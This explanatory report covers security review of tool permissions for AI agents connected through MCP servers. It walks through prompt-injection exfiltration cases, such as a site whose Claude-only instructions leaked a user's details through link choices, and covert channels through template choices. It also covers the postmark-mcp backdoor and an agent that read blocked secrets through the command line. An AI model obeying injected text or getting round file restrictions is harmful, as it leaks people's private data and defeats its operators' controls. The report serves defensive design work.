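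Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site with instructions for AI assistants to identify their user by following links through its pages, one letter at a time. Paul learned each letter from the link Claude chose, and so obtained the name, home city and employer mentioned earlier. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page to check it would have seen nothing suspicious. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

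The attacker had supplied the options, and Claude's sequence of choices encoded the data, so Claude never had to write a secret into an address. An approver who limits a parameter to a list of values should therefore find out who can add to the list and who can see which value the agent picks.

Other lists of approved domains have failed because an attacker could use a domain on them. Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data there. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that records web requests. Restricting one tool also does little if another tool in the role can do the same thing. Antigravity blocked its agent from opening certain files containing secrets, but the agent read one through the command line instead.

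### Split the job between two roles

The support team could use two agents, a reading agent that keeps the ticket and customer tools and a sending agent that gets the messaging tools.

| What passes between the agents | Reading agent | Sending agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template number and a customer number | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 × 2 = 0 | No path for a record's text |
| Free text | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

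In the first arrangement, ordinary software checks that both numbers are valid, and the messaging server looks up the address. In the second, a malicious ticket can get the reading agent to put someone's payment history into the text, which the sending agent then delivers. The separate counts are equally good for both arrangements, so the approver has to inspect the hand-over between the agents, including any folder or ticket notes that both can use.

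The safe arrangement can send customers only standard replies, so a person has to handle any question that fits no template. But the sending side no longer needs a language model, since a short program can send template 7 to customer 812.

Numbers can still carry a little information. With 20 templates, each message can convey log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An attacker who got the reading agent to pick templates according to a code could learn a five-digit number from four messages, because four choices allow 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. This is the same kind of leak as the web-fetch one, but slower. Limiting replies to one per ticket and taking the customer number from the ticket system instead of the model would slow it further.

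Dividing the work among agents without restricting what they hand over to each other achieves much less. Shi and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo with one coordinating agent and six specialists for areas such as email, banking and travel. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often than against a single agent, and the system also completed slightly fewer tasks.

### Block calls once the agent has read untrusted text

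Software outside the model can record whether a session has read anything an outsider could have written and, once it has, block tools that send data or make important changes. The role's permissions still include the 12 combinations, but an attacker can't complete any of them, because the software blocks `send_email` once the session reads the ticket containing the attacker's instruction.

The rule also blocks legitimate replies, because every support task starts with a ticket. For this role, it would have about the same effect as refusing the server. It suits a role that rarely needs both abilities in one session, such as an agent that emails internal reports in the morning and researches competitors' websites in the afternoon. Each session has to start with an empty context.

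The rule also fails if someone wrongly marks a source as trusted. For example, if notes copied from a customer's email are marked as internal, an agent that reads them would keep its sending tools while following the customer's instructions.

### How labels follow the data

A more precise control, called information-flow control, tracks each piece of data so that it blocks only the calls that would do harm. In the version that Costa and colleagues describe, each piece of data has a label showing whether an outsider could have influenced it and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only those who may read every input may read the result.

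Suppose Ana writes a ticket asking the agent to email her Ben's payment history.

| Data in the agent's context | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket | No | Ana, staff |
| Ana's payment history | Yes | Ana, staff |
| Ben's payment history | Yes | Ben, staff |
| Ana's ticket and Ana's history | No | {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ana, staff} = {Ana, staff} |
| Ana's ticket and Ben's history | No | {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff} |

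Before each call, software compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that suit most tools. A tool that changes something important may run only if the decision to call it came from trusted data. A tool that sends data may run if the decision was trusted, or if every recipient is allowed to read what it sends.

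Under the second rule, the agent can send Ana her own history even though it has read her ticket, but it can't send her Ben's because she isn't one of its permitted readers. All 12 paths remain in the tool list, but none can deliver another customer's data as long as the labels are right. This works better than limiting recipients to customers on file, and the agent can still write an individual answer.

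The labels have to be specific enough for this to work. If the database tool marked every record as just "private", the software would have to block Ana's own history too. Somebody also has to write a wrapper for each tool to attach the labels, since ordinary tools don't supply them. And if one session handled Ana's ticket and then Ben's, only staff would remain as permitted readers, and every later reply would fail. The support agent should therefore start a new session for each ticket.

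### Hiding text from the model that plans

Labels alone would still stop many useful calls, because one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the model that chooses the tool calls. The model sees only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`, and can pass that name to another tool. It can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so nothing in them can affect where it sends them.

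CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on anything the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. The paper also warns that even this restricted Python is hard to analyse before it runs, which weakens guarantees about how information flows.

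Many jobs do depend on what the text says. For these, FIDES can send the hidden text to a second model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed form. In one example, the second model reads some emails and answers yes or no to whether any sender asked for a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the first model can safely use it to decide whether to create a calendar event. The support agent could use the same method to choose one of 20 templates.

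The fixed answer protects the decision, but the attacker may still supply other details. In the calendar example, the second model also extracts the date and guests from the email, so whoever wrote the email can choose the guests unless the policy restricts that argument. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only data sent directly, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something, as the owner of the web-fetch site did.

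These systems assume that the tool servers are honest. They would not stop a malicious server from misusing data the agent was allowed to give it, so they can't make up for a review that failed to detect the malicious server. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences with their list of 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems, including impersonated and altered servers, and concluded that no single defence covered more than 34% of the list.

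### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

With policy checks on, no attack in AgentDojo caused a policy violation by either FIDES or an ordinary agent that tracked labels but did not hide text. The two agents differed in how much work they could still do. The table gives the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
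| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced average completion across the four settings from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent and to 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasise FIDES's 8-point gain over the ordinary agent with checks, but the 34-point loss compared with no protection also matters to an organisation deciding whether to adopt such a system. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model for this purpose, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points.

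Many of the lost tasks were ones the policy should block. In the banking setting, users often ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would exploit. The supplier-invoice agent would have the same problem. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to decide its next step from data it had read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An approver can estimate that share for the role to get a rough idea of how many tasks the policy would block.

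The weakness of the perfect security result is that the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A real organisation has to guess where attacks will come from and may miss one.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, later built PRUDENTIA on top of it. PRUDENTIA tells the model which rules apply and how its data is labelled, so that the model can plan around them. The team compared how often each system needed a person to approve something, with the following results for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

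| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Tracks labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

This comparison is more favourable to information-flow control because it assumes the alternative is a person approving every important action. PRUDENTIA's gains over FIDES also depended on the model. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

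On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for any approvals. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the site and model. But WASP's ordinary tasks consist of posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to act on what it reads, whereas the support agent usually does.

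### Who writes the policy

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that track the flow of information from those that check calls against a written policy. A person or another model can write that policy. FIDES needs labels and a few general rules, which the organisation sets in advance. In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more.

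A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, and Progent blocks everything else. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that user. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the policy has no entry for sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

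A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, compares each proposed policy with the old one. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but one that would allow any new call needs approval.

The solver can't determine whether a new permission is legitimate. When the support agent reads Ana's ticket, it may need permission to look up Ana's payments. A malicious ticket can make the agent request permission to look up Ben's. Both requests would expand the policy, and both result from something the agent has read. The organisation can approve all expansions, refuse them all, or have a person decide.

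Shi and colleagues mostly tested the first choice, which they regard as the worst case. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report little loss in completed tasks. Refusing all expansions was safer still. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. In the ASB attacks that succeeded, the attacker's tool usually had a name and description much like those of a tool the task needed.

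*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent relies on a model to ignore hostile text when updating the policies. The second objection seems to concern a version of Progent without the solver, but it still applies if the organisation approves every expansion automatically.

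For a standing role, the approver can write a few fixed rules and let the model write narrower ones for each task. Progent supports this by giving the fixed rules priority. For example, a rule that `send_email` may write only to the ticket's customer would hold whatever rules the model proposed later.

### Require human approval

Asking a person to approve each message is easy to set up, and many hosts already support it. The support role would keep its 12 paths, but each would work only if an employee approved a message that should not go out. How much this helps depends on how carefully people read the requests.

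Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in Anthropic's study, described earlier, only 13.6% of the paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

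At those rates, human approval adds very little protection. If injected text gets past the model once in 100 attempts, a person who catches 13.6% of the resulting calls lowers the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.86%, and one who catches 5% lowers it to 0.95%.

A support team might do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects. A wrong recipient is also easier to notice than a dangerous command, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing these requests with its own automated check. But a support employee may approve hundreds of replies a day, well beyond the point at which the testers' refusals fell to 5%.

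People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests asking for approval less often and about more meaningful decisions. The support team could let replies go out automatically when they contain only the customer's own data, and have an employee review the rest. The review request should show the recipient and whose records the agent used, and both should come from the labels rather than the agent's own description.

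PRUDENTIA also reduces approval requests by letting a person approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task, and the agent can complete all ten. But a hidden instruction in an endorsed email has the same authority as the rest of the text, so this would be a poor way to handle tickets from strangers. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer always stops a malicious call, but Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do so.

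Users may turn approval off. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If a grant depends on human approval, an administrator has to enforce the approval setting so users can't change it.

An automated check can take over some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that its automated check missed. In a separate test with the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Those miss rates are much lower than the testers', but a determined attacker can keep trying. An automated check is therefore useful as a second layer for the support role, in addition to a rule that limits each reply to one customer's data.

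### Accept the risk in writing

Accepting the risk in writing leaves all 12 paths open, but it can be reasonable when the possible harm is small and the job needs every part of the combination. A company might withhold `get_payment_history` and accept the remaining 8 paths because it could tolerate the loss of some order histories.

The record should name the outcome the company is accepting, the paths that remain, the restrictions it relies on and the largest loss it expects. If the company relies on a model's resistance to attack, the record should also name the model and the host application. An entry such as "the risk is low" isn't enough, because an auditor can't later use it to tell whether anything has changed.

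Limits on quantity make the largest possible loss easier to estimate. If the customer database returns one record per call and allows 30 calls an hour, an attack that goes unnoticed for a day can take at most 720 records. Willison similarly recommends giving coding agents credentials only for accounts outside production, with strict spending limits.

Accepting a risk also has a moral limit. When payment records leak, customers suffer most of the harm, and they have not agreed to it. A manager can reasonably accept the risk of a spoiled test database on the company's behalf, but has much less right to accept a risk to other people's money or privacy.

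### Choosing a remedy

The first option is to remove one part of the combination entirely. If the job needs every part, the best substitute is a rule that software enforces outside the model, such as allowing each reply to go only to the customer whose data it contains. Human approval and a model that resists manipulation can reduce the risk further, but neither should be the only protection against serious harm.

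Refusing to grant the server is the only sound answer when the harm would be serious or permanent, the job needs the whole combination, and nothing outside the model can prevent the harmful call. Refusal is also the answer when the organisation doesn't trust the server, since most other remedies assume that its tools work as described.

| Combination | Remedy to try first | If the job needs every part | Refuse if |
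|---|---|---|---|
| U, P and O | Remove all outbound tools, or all private-data tools | Let the agent send people only data they may read, or pass only fixed values to a separate sender | The agent can read other people's sensitive records and choose what to send to outsiders |
| U and a tool that deletes | Withhold the deletion tool | Allow only deletions that staff can undo, or block the tool after the agent reads outside text | Outside text can lead to a permanent loss |
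| U and a tool that changes login details | Withhold the tool | Have staff verify the person and make the change | The agent can hand over an account by itself |
| Creating and approving payments | Put the tools in separate roles | Have a person compare the payment with independent records | One agent could complete a large payment alone |
| A tool that changes the agent's permissions | Withhold the tool | Limit it to a fixed list, and check the role as if it already had everything on the list | The agent can add permissions that nobody has reviewed |
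| A tool that runs any code | Replace it with tools for specific tasks | Run it in a sandbox with no private data and no network access | It can reach private data and the internet |

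## When to repeat the check and who should sign it

When an approver lets the support agent write only to the customer who opened the ticket, they are judging the role as it is that day. The agent's tools, its data and the text in its memory can change afterwards, often without anyone requesting a new grant.

### How an approval goes out of date

A server's operator can change its tools after approval. Acharya and Gupta describe three ways to exploit this: altering a tool the user has already accepted, reverting to an old version with known flaws, and adding abilities in steps that each look minor. None of the three attack benchmarks they compare fully covers such changes, so there is little evidence of how often the attacks work.

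A seemingly harmless update can cause the same problem. Suppose the help-desk vendor adds an argument to `add_internal_note` that makes notes visible to customers. The support role would go from no theft paths to six, even though it still lacks the messaging server and nobody requested new access. MCP lets a server announce that its tool list has changed, but if the host automatically loads the new list, the agent can use the new argument before anyone has reviewed it.

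The data behind a tool can become more sensitive while the tool stays the same. A company might accept the risk of leaking some order histories and then start selling medical products, so that an order reveals a customer's illness. `get_orders` would have the same code and P label, but the reason for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

Two teams can also extend the same role at once. Suppose the support role had only its ticket tools, and one team asked for the customer database while another asked for messaging. With the database alone, the role would have 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 theft paths, and with messaging alone it would have 2 × 0 × 2 = 0, so both requests would pass. With both, it would have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. To prevent this, somebody has to run the check again when each grant takes effect, using the tools the role has by then.

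A stranger's text can stay in an agent's memory until a later grant makes it dangerous. If a ticket instructs the support agent to email payment histories to an outside address, the agent can't comply while its role has no outbound tool. But if the agent saves the instruction in its notes, it may read it again weeks later, when it has `send_email`. An agent that gains an outbound or state-changing tool should therefore start with an empty memory, or the approver should count the memory as another source of untrusted text.

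### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi counted fifteen versions that worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing email to an address at what appeared to be another of the developer's side projects. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept running.

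The developer of postmark-mcp released all the clean versions within about two days, and the malicious ones were available for about eight. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the first version appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and Snyk found the package gone from npm that day. These dates don't support the claim in Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* that the backdoor forwarded email "for months", or Koi's description of a tool that had become trusted infrastructure.

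The number of organisations affected is also uncertain. Koi guessed 300, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation can account for several of them.

Most of the checks described so far would have missed the change. Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, which adds the hidden recipient inside the function that sends the email, so the tool's definition, including its name and arguments, gave no sign of it. `sendEmail` would have kept the labels O and C, so the role would have gained no flow paths. A gateway that restricted the recipient in the agent's call would not have blocked the extra address, because the server added it after receiving the call. Postmark's systems delivered the copies, so only ordinary traffic to Postmark would have crossed the company's firewall. The tool's reply to the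 agent named only the intended recipient.

Even a live test could have missed the hidden copy, because only one of the package's two tools for sending email added it in the published code. A tester who used the other tool, which sent messages from a template, would have found nothing wrong.

Two simple precautions would have worked. An organisation that had approved version 1.0.15, and installed only that version, would never have run the malicious line. The approver could also have asked Postmark whether the package was genuine. Postmark states that it had not published its MCP server on npm. A listing in the official MCP registry would not have settled the question, since Errico and colleagues found that the registry requires publishers to prove they own the repository or domain, but does not require a code review.

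Checking the publisher isn't always enough. In November 2025, a self-spreading program compromised the genuine MCP server package of Postman, an unrelated company that makes software for testing APIs. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, records that the malicious code stole tokens.

### More tools that change things

The tools people connect to agents have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. Tools that act on their surroundings, for example by editing files, sending email or moving money, rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

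This is a share of downloads, not of all tools. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools. Acharya and Gupta mistakenly cite the rise as a share of all tools.

The download figures cover 3,854 of the servers, count installations rather than calls, and leave out servers that vendors host. Stein did not follow changes to individual servers, so the study can't show how often a server changes after approval. Still, it suggests that a role approved in late 2024 and extended since is likely to have gained state-changing tools. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. A browser tool that can click and type on any site is U, O and C, and also P if it is logged in to a private account.

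### Triggers for a new check

Some of these changes are easy to detect automatically, while others depend on somebody reporting them.

| Trigger | How to detect it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A tool appears or its definition changes | Compare fingerprints of the definitions | New code behind an unchanged definition |
| The server's code changes | Pin the exact version | Changes to a server that its vendor hosts |
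| The role gains a server, a credential or a host tool | Compare scans of the whole role | Changes that leave every label the same |
| Data becomes more sensitive, or outsiders can now write to it | Ask the data's owner to report it | Changes that the owner doesn't connect with the agent |
| The host or model changes | Compare both with the grant record | A vendor's unannounced update to the model |
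| The grant reaches its expiry date | Set the date when approving it | Anything that happens before then |
| A tool goes unused | Check the log of calls | Tools that the job needs only occasionally |

A program can fingerprint each tool by putting its name, description, arguments and annotations in a fixed order and computing a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that changes if any part of the definition does. It then compares this with the hash stored at approval. If the hash is new or different, the gateway or host should withhold the tool until someone has reviewed it.

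Both correcting a spelling mistake and adding an argument change the hash of a tool's definition, so the program should show the reviewer exactly which words differ. The reviewer still has to read them, because a tool's description can contain an instruction to the model. The program should always compare the current definition with the approved one, not the previous day's. Otherwise a server could gain a dangerous ability through a series of changes that each look too small to matter.

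Pinning means installing one exact version of a server and of the packages it depends on, and refusing all others until someone approves them. Many installations do the opposite. One typical command that Stein quotes installs the latest version of a browser server. The version that a server reports is also poor evidence of which code is installed, since the malicious postmark-mcp code reported version 1.0.0 to clients, so the organisation should store a hash of the package itself.

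A pinned server doesn't receive security fixes. Errico and colleagues cite `mcp-remote`, a package with over 437,000 downloads. A flaw in it let a malicious server run code on the user's computer, and an organisation that had pinned a vulnerable version would have remained exposed. Somebody therefore has to watch for security releases and review them quickly.

Only the vendor can pin a hosted server, so the best substitute is to compare the agent's calls with an independent record of what happened. For an email tool, a program could check the delivery service's log for recipients that the agent never named. This check would have exposed postmark-mcp's blind copies after the first message.

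Comparing successive scans shows how the role as a whole has changed. Each scan should recalculate the flow paths from the current tool list and report any that are not in the approved record. In its article on postmark-mcp, Snyk recommends running its scanner on the machines where agents work and in the automated tests that developers run on new code. Snyk also acknowledges that the postmark-mcp attack was a backdoor in code and did not use prompts. Two scans of that server's tool definitions would have looked the same.

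Expiry dates are useful for catching slow changes, such as data becoming more sensitive or a team losing interest in a tool. A role whose safety depends on a restriction might need a new check every three months, and a role with no dangerous combination might need one every year. These intervals are matters of judgement, and neither would have caught a backdoor that was available for only eight days. When a grant expires, access should stop unless somebody has repeated the check. An expiry date achieves very little if the owner can renew the grant with one click.

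Tools that nobody has used since the last check should be removed. The owner can usually do this without a full review, unless the tool protects the role in some way. If the job needs the tool again, the team can make a new request.

### Who should approve a grant

The requester knows what the job needs and should explain it, but should not approve the grant. The requesting team benefits from the new server, while customers or another department may suffer most of the harm. The team may also not recognise the danger. Errico and colleagues point out that MCP lets users connect systems without an engineer. They describe someone who installs a server to help with support tickets without realising that the agent will now read malicious instructions in them.

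The owner of the private data has a stake even when the new server never touches that data. When the support team asks for messaging, it names an email service in its request but not the customer database, even though the database's records could now leak. The database's owner may have agreed to let the agent read those records because the role had no way to send anything out.

The owner of the outbound channel has a different interest. If the agent leaks data by email, the message comes from the company's own address, and the owner has to handle the complaints and may have to suspend the service. The owner also knows details that the requester may not, such as whether the server accepts blind copies or logs every recipient.

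The database's owner sees no change in the agent's access, and the channel's owner sees a request that looks like one more application sending email. Neither can judge the combination alone, so both should see the complete path before they sign. The ticket queue's owner can say who can write a ticket but needn't approve the grant, since the data at risk isn't in the queue.

| Result of the check | Who should sign |
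|---|---|
| Nothing new | The role's owner |
| A new path for data theft | The owners of the private data and the outbound channel |
| A new way to delete, pay or publish | The owner of the system that the tool changes |
| A new way to change permissions | The person responsible for access control |

If both owners had to review every request, they would probably start approving requests without reading them, as the developers in Anthropic's permission study often did. Each owner should review only new paths that run through their own systems. A server that adds only `list_templates` would not need either owner's review.

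In a small company, one person may own the data, the channel and the role. A colleague outside the requesting team should then approve the grant, even if that colleague needs help with the technical parts. An agent should never approve a grant, because injected text could make it approve the tool an attacker needs.

### A grant record for the support role

The record must be detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to repeat the decision. It must list at least the tools, their labels, the new flow paths, the remedy, the owner and the expiry date. The following example assumes that the support team gets email but not text messages, and that a gateway enforces the restrictions.

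| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The support team wants the agent to answer customers by email |
| Tools granted | `send_email`, `list_templates` |
| Tools withheld | `send_sms` |
| Server | Messaging server 2.3.1, run by the company; package hash and tool fingerprints stored |
| New labels | `send_email`: O, C; `list_templates`: none |
| Labels already in the role | `read_ticket`, `search_tickets`: U; `get_customer`, `get_orders`, `get_payment_history`: P; `add_internal_note`: C |
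| New flow paths | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, all for theft of customer data |
| Remedy | Ticket searches and customer lookups work only for the customer who opened the ticket. Email goes only to that customer's address on file, in plain text and without copies. Each ticket gets a new session with no stored memory. |
| Test | A ticket from one test customer asked for another's payments, and the gateway refused the lookup |
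| Paths left after the remedy | 0 for theft of another customer's data |
| Assumptions | No tool in the role can change a customer's address. Internal notes stay internal. Only staff can edit templates. |
| Remaining risk | The agent may send a customer wrong information about their own account |
| Requested by | Support team leader |
| Approved by | Owner of the customer database; owner of outgoing email |
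| Role's owner | Head of support operations |
| Check again if | A fingerprint, version, credential or assumption changes, or the role gains a tool |
| Approved on | 7 October 2026 |
| Expires on | 7 January 2027 |

The assumptions are easy to leave out, but they can reveal a danger that the path count doesn't. Suppose that in November another team asks to add `update_customer_email`, which changes the email address on a customer's account. Its label is C, so the number of theft paths stays at six. But an attacker who got the agent to put a new address on someone else's account might then be able to open a ticket as that customer and receive their payment history. An approver who read the record would see that the new tool contradicts the record's first assumption.

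An auditor can use the same record to test the role by requesting the current tool list with the role's own credentials, comparing it with the fingerprints, and repeating the test with two dummy customers. Any tool on the list but not in a record is either an unapproved grant or a change that nobody noticed.

### What official guidance asks for

Official and professional guidance strongly supports least privilege but gives the approver much less help with combinations.

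OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a Top 10 for MCP, still in beta. Several entries concern approvals that go out of date. "Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep" covers temporary or loosely defined permissions that expand over time, and "Shadow MCP Servers" covers servers that staff run without approval. "Context Injection & Over-Sharing" covers information that passes between tasks or users through shared or stored context. The ten summaries include no recommendation to check several servers together. Cycode, a software security vendor, pairs the list with defences in its *OWASP MCP Top 10*. These include permissions that expire automatically and signed, pinned tools, which help with changes to a server but not with combinations of servers.

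In December, OWASP (2025) announced a separate Top 10 for agents, which includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs. The security vendor Aikido's remedies for it are narrow permissions, sandboxes, argument checks and a policy check on every call. These apply to one tool or call at a time. They could limit the damage from a dangerous combination, but they would not show an approver that a new server had created one.

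OWASP's announcement also gives the GitHub theft as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability, in which someone poisons a component that the agent uses. But nobody had tampered with the GitHub server, so an organisation that looked only for tampered components would have found nothing to fix.

*MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy* (2026), an academic list of 38 threats, names chains of tools as a danger and maps each threat to OWASP's categories. It claims that earlier work did not adequately cover such chains. That claim is too strong, since Zhao and colleagues had built and attacked ten of them the year before. As a list of threats, the taxonomy also doesn't require anyone to check a role.

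The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to addressing the approver's problem, but so far it has only raised questions. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent combines after it gets access to new tools, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper proposes work on tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, but it doesn't require a combination check or least privilege for each tool.

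The draft has yet to become finished guidance. The announcement of a November talk by one of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, mentions more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. (The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".)

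In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six cyber security agencies call strict least privilege critical. In its notice of the guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), warns that agents' autonomy and interconnectedness create new risks, including privilege escalation and emergent behaviour. CISA therefore recognises that connected systems can be dangerous in ways that separate ones are not, but its notice doesn't include a test for a role's combined tools. The agencies' examples of excessive access, the calendar bot and the email assistant, each involve a single agent with too much access to one kind of system.

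Older management standards don't fill the gap. Errico and colleagues found in November 2025 that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework did not specifically address data flows between systems that an agent connects. They also found that the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 had no specific controls for monitoring an agent's tool calls.

An organisation that wants combination checks therefore has to put them in its own access policy. The policy could require that no grant takes effect until someone has checked the role's complete tool list and the owners of the affected systems have signed for every new path the grant creates. An auditor could then pick a few roles at random and check their signed records.
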